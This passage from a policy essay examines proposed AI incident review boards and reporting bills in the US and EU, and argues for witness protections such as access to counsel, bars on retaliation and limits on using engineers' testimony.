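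A board that assigns no blame can still publish a witness's interview, and a prosecutor or an employer can read it. Even a bar on using the board's findings might leave her own words usable, as it does after a plane crash. None of these accounts mentions a right to bring a lawyer, money to pay for one, a ban on retaliation or any limit on the use of testimony. These gaps are more serious with Markey's board because it could subpoena an engineer and force her to attend. She could still claim her right against self-incrimination, but she would have to know when to use it.

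The Department of Homeland Security's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023) proposed a permanent legal basis for the board, a panel that studied major hacks. The bill would have kept the board's reports out of damages suits and protected documents and testimony that people gave voluntarily. Congress didn't pass it, and the department dismissed the board's members in January 2025.

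Other proposals concentrate on reports by companies:

- Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would give certain developers seven days to report dangerous behaviour, with penalties of up to $2 million per violation. The reports would stay confidential, but the Commerce Secretary could use them to enforce the law (PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act*).
- The FRONTIER Act would open a confidential channel to developers and the public. *Congress moves at tech pace the frontier act* criticises it for including no whistleblower protection.
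- A draft for the Pentagon from June 2026 promises only that a good-faith report won't, by itself, lead to "adverse contract action" (*New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*). That reassures a contractor's owners more than its engineers.

In the EU, developers must investigate serious incidents themselves, but no rule specifically requires providers of AI systems to report the findings, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). An engineer's account may therefore never reach anyone outside the company unless she reports it herself.

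If both American investigation bills lapse with this Congress, their sponsors could add rules for witnesses when they reintroduce them. They could copy the NTSB rule that gives witnesses a right to a representative and the chemical board's rule on lawyers with conflicts of interest, and bar anyone from using an individual's interview against her in a lawsuit or disciplinary hearing. They should also fund lawyers, which the transport and chemical rules don't do. At the $800 an hour assumed earlier, giving ten witnesses 20 hours of independent advice each would cost $160,000.
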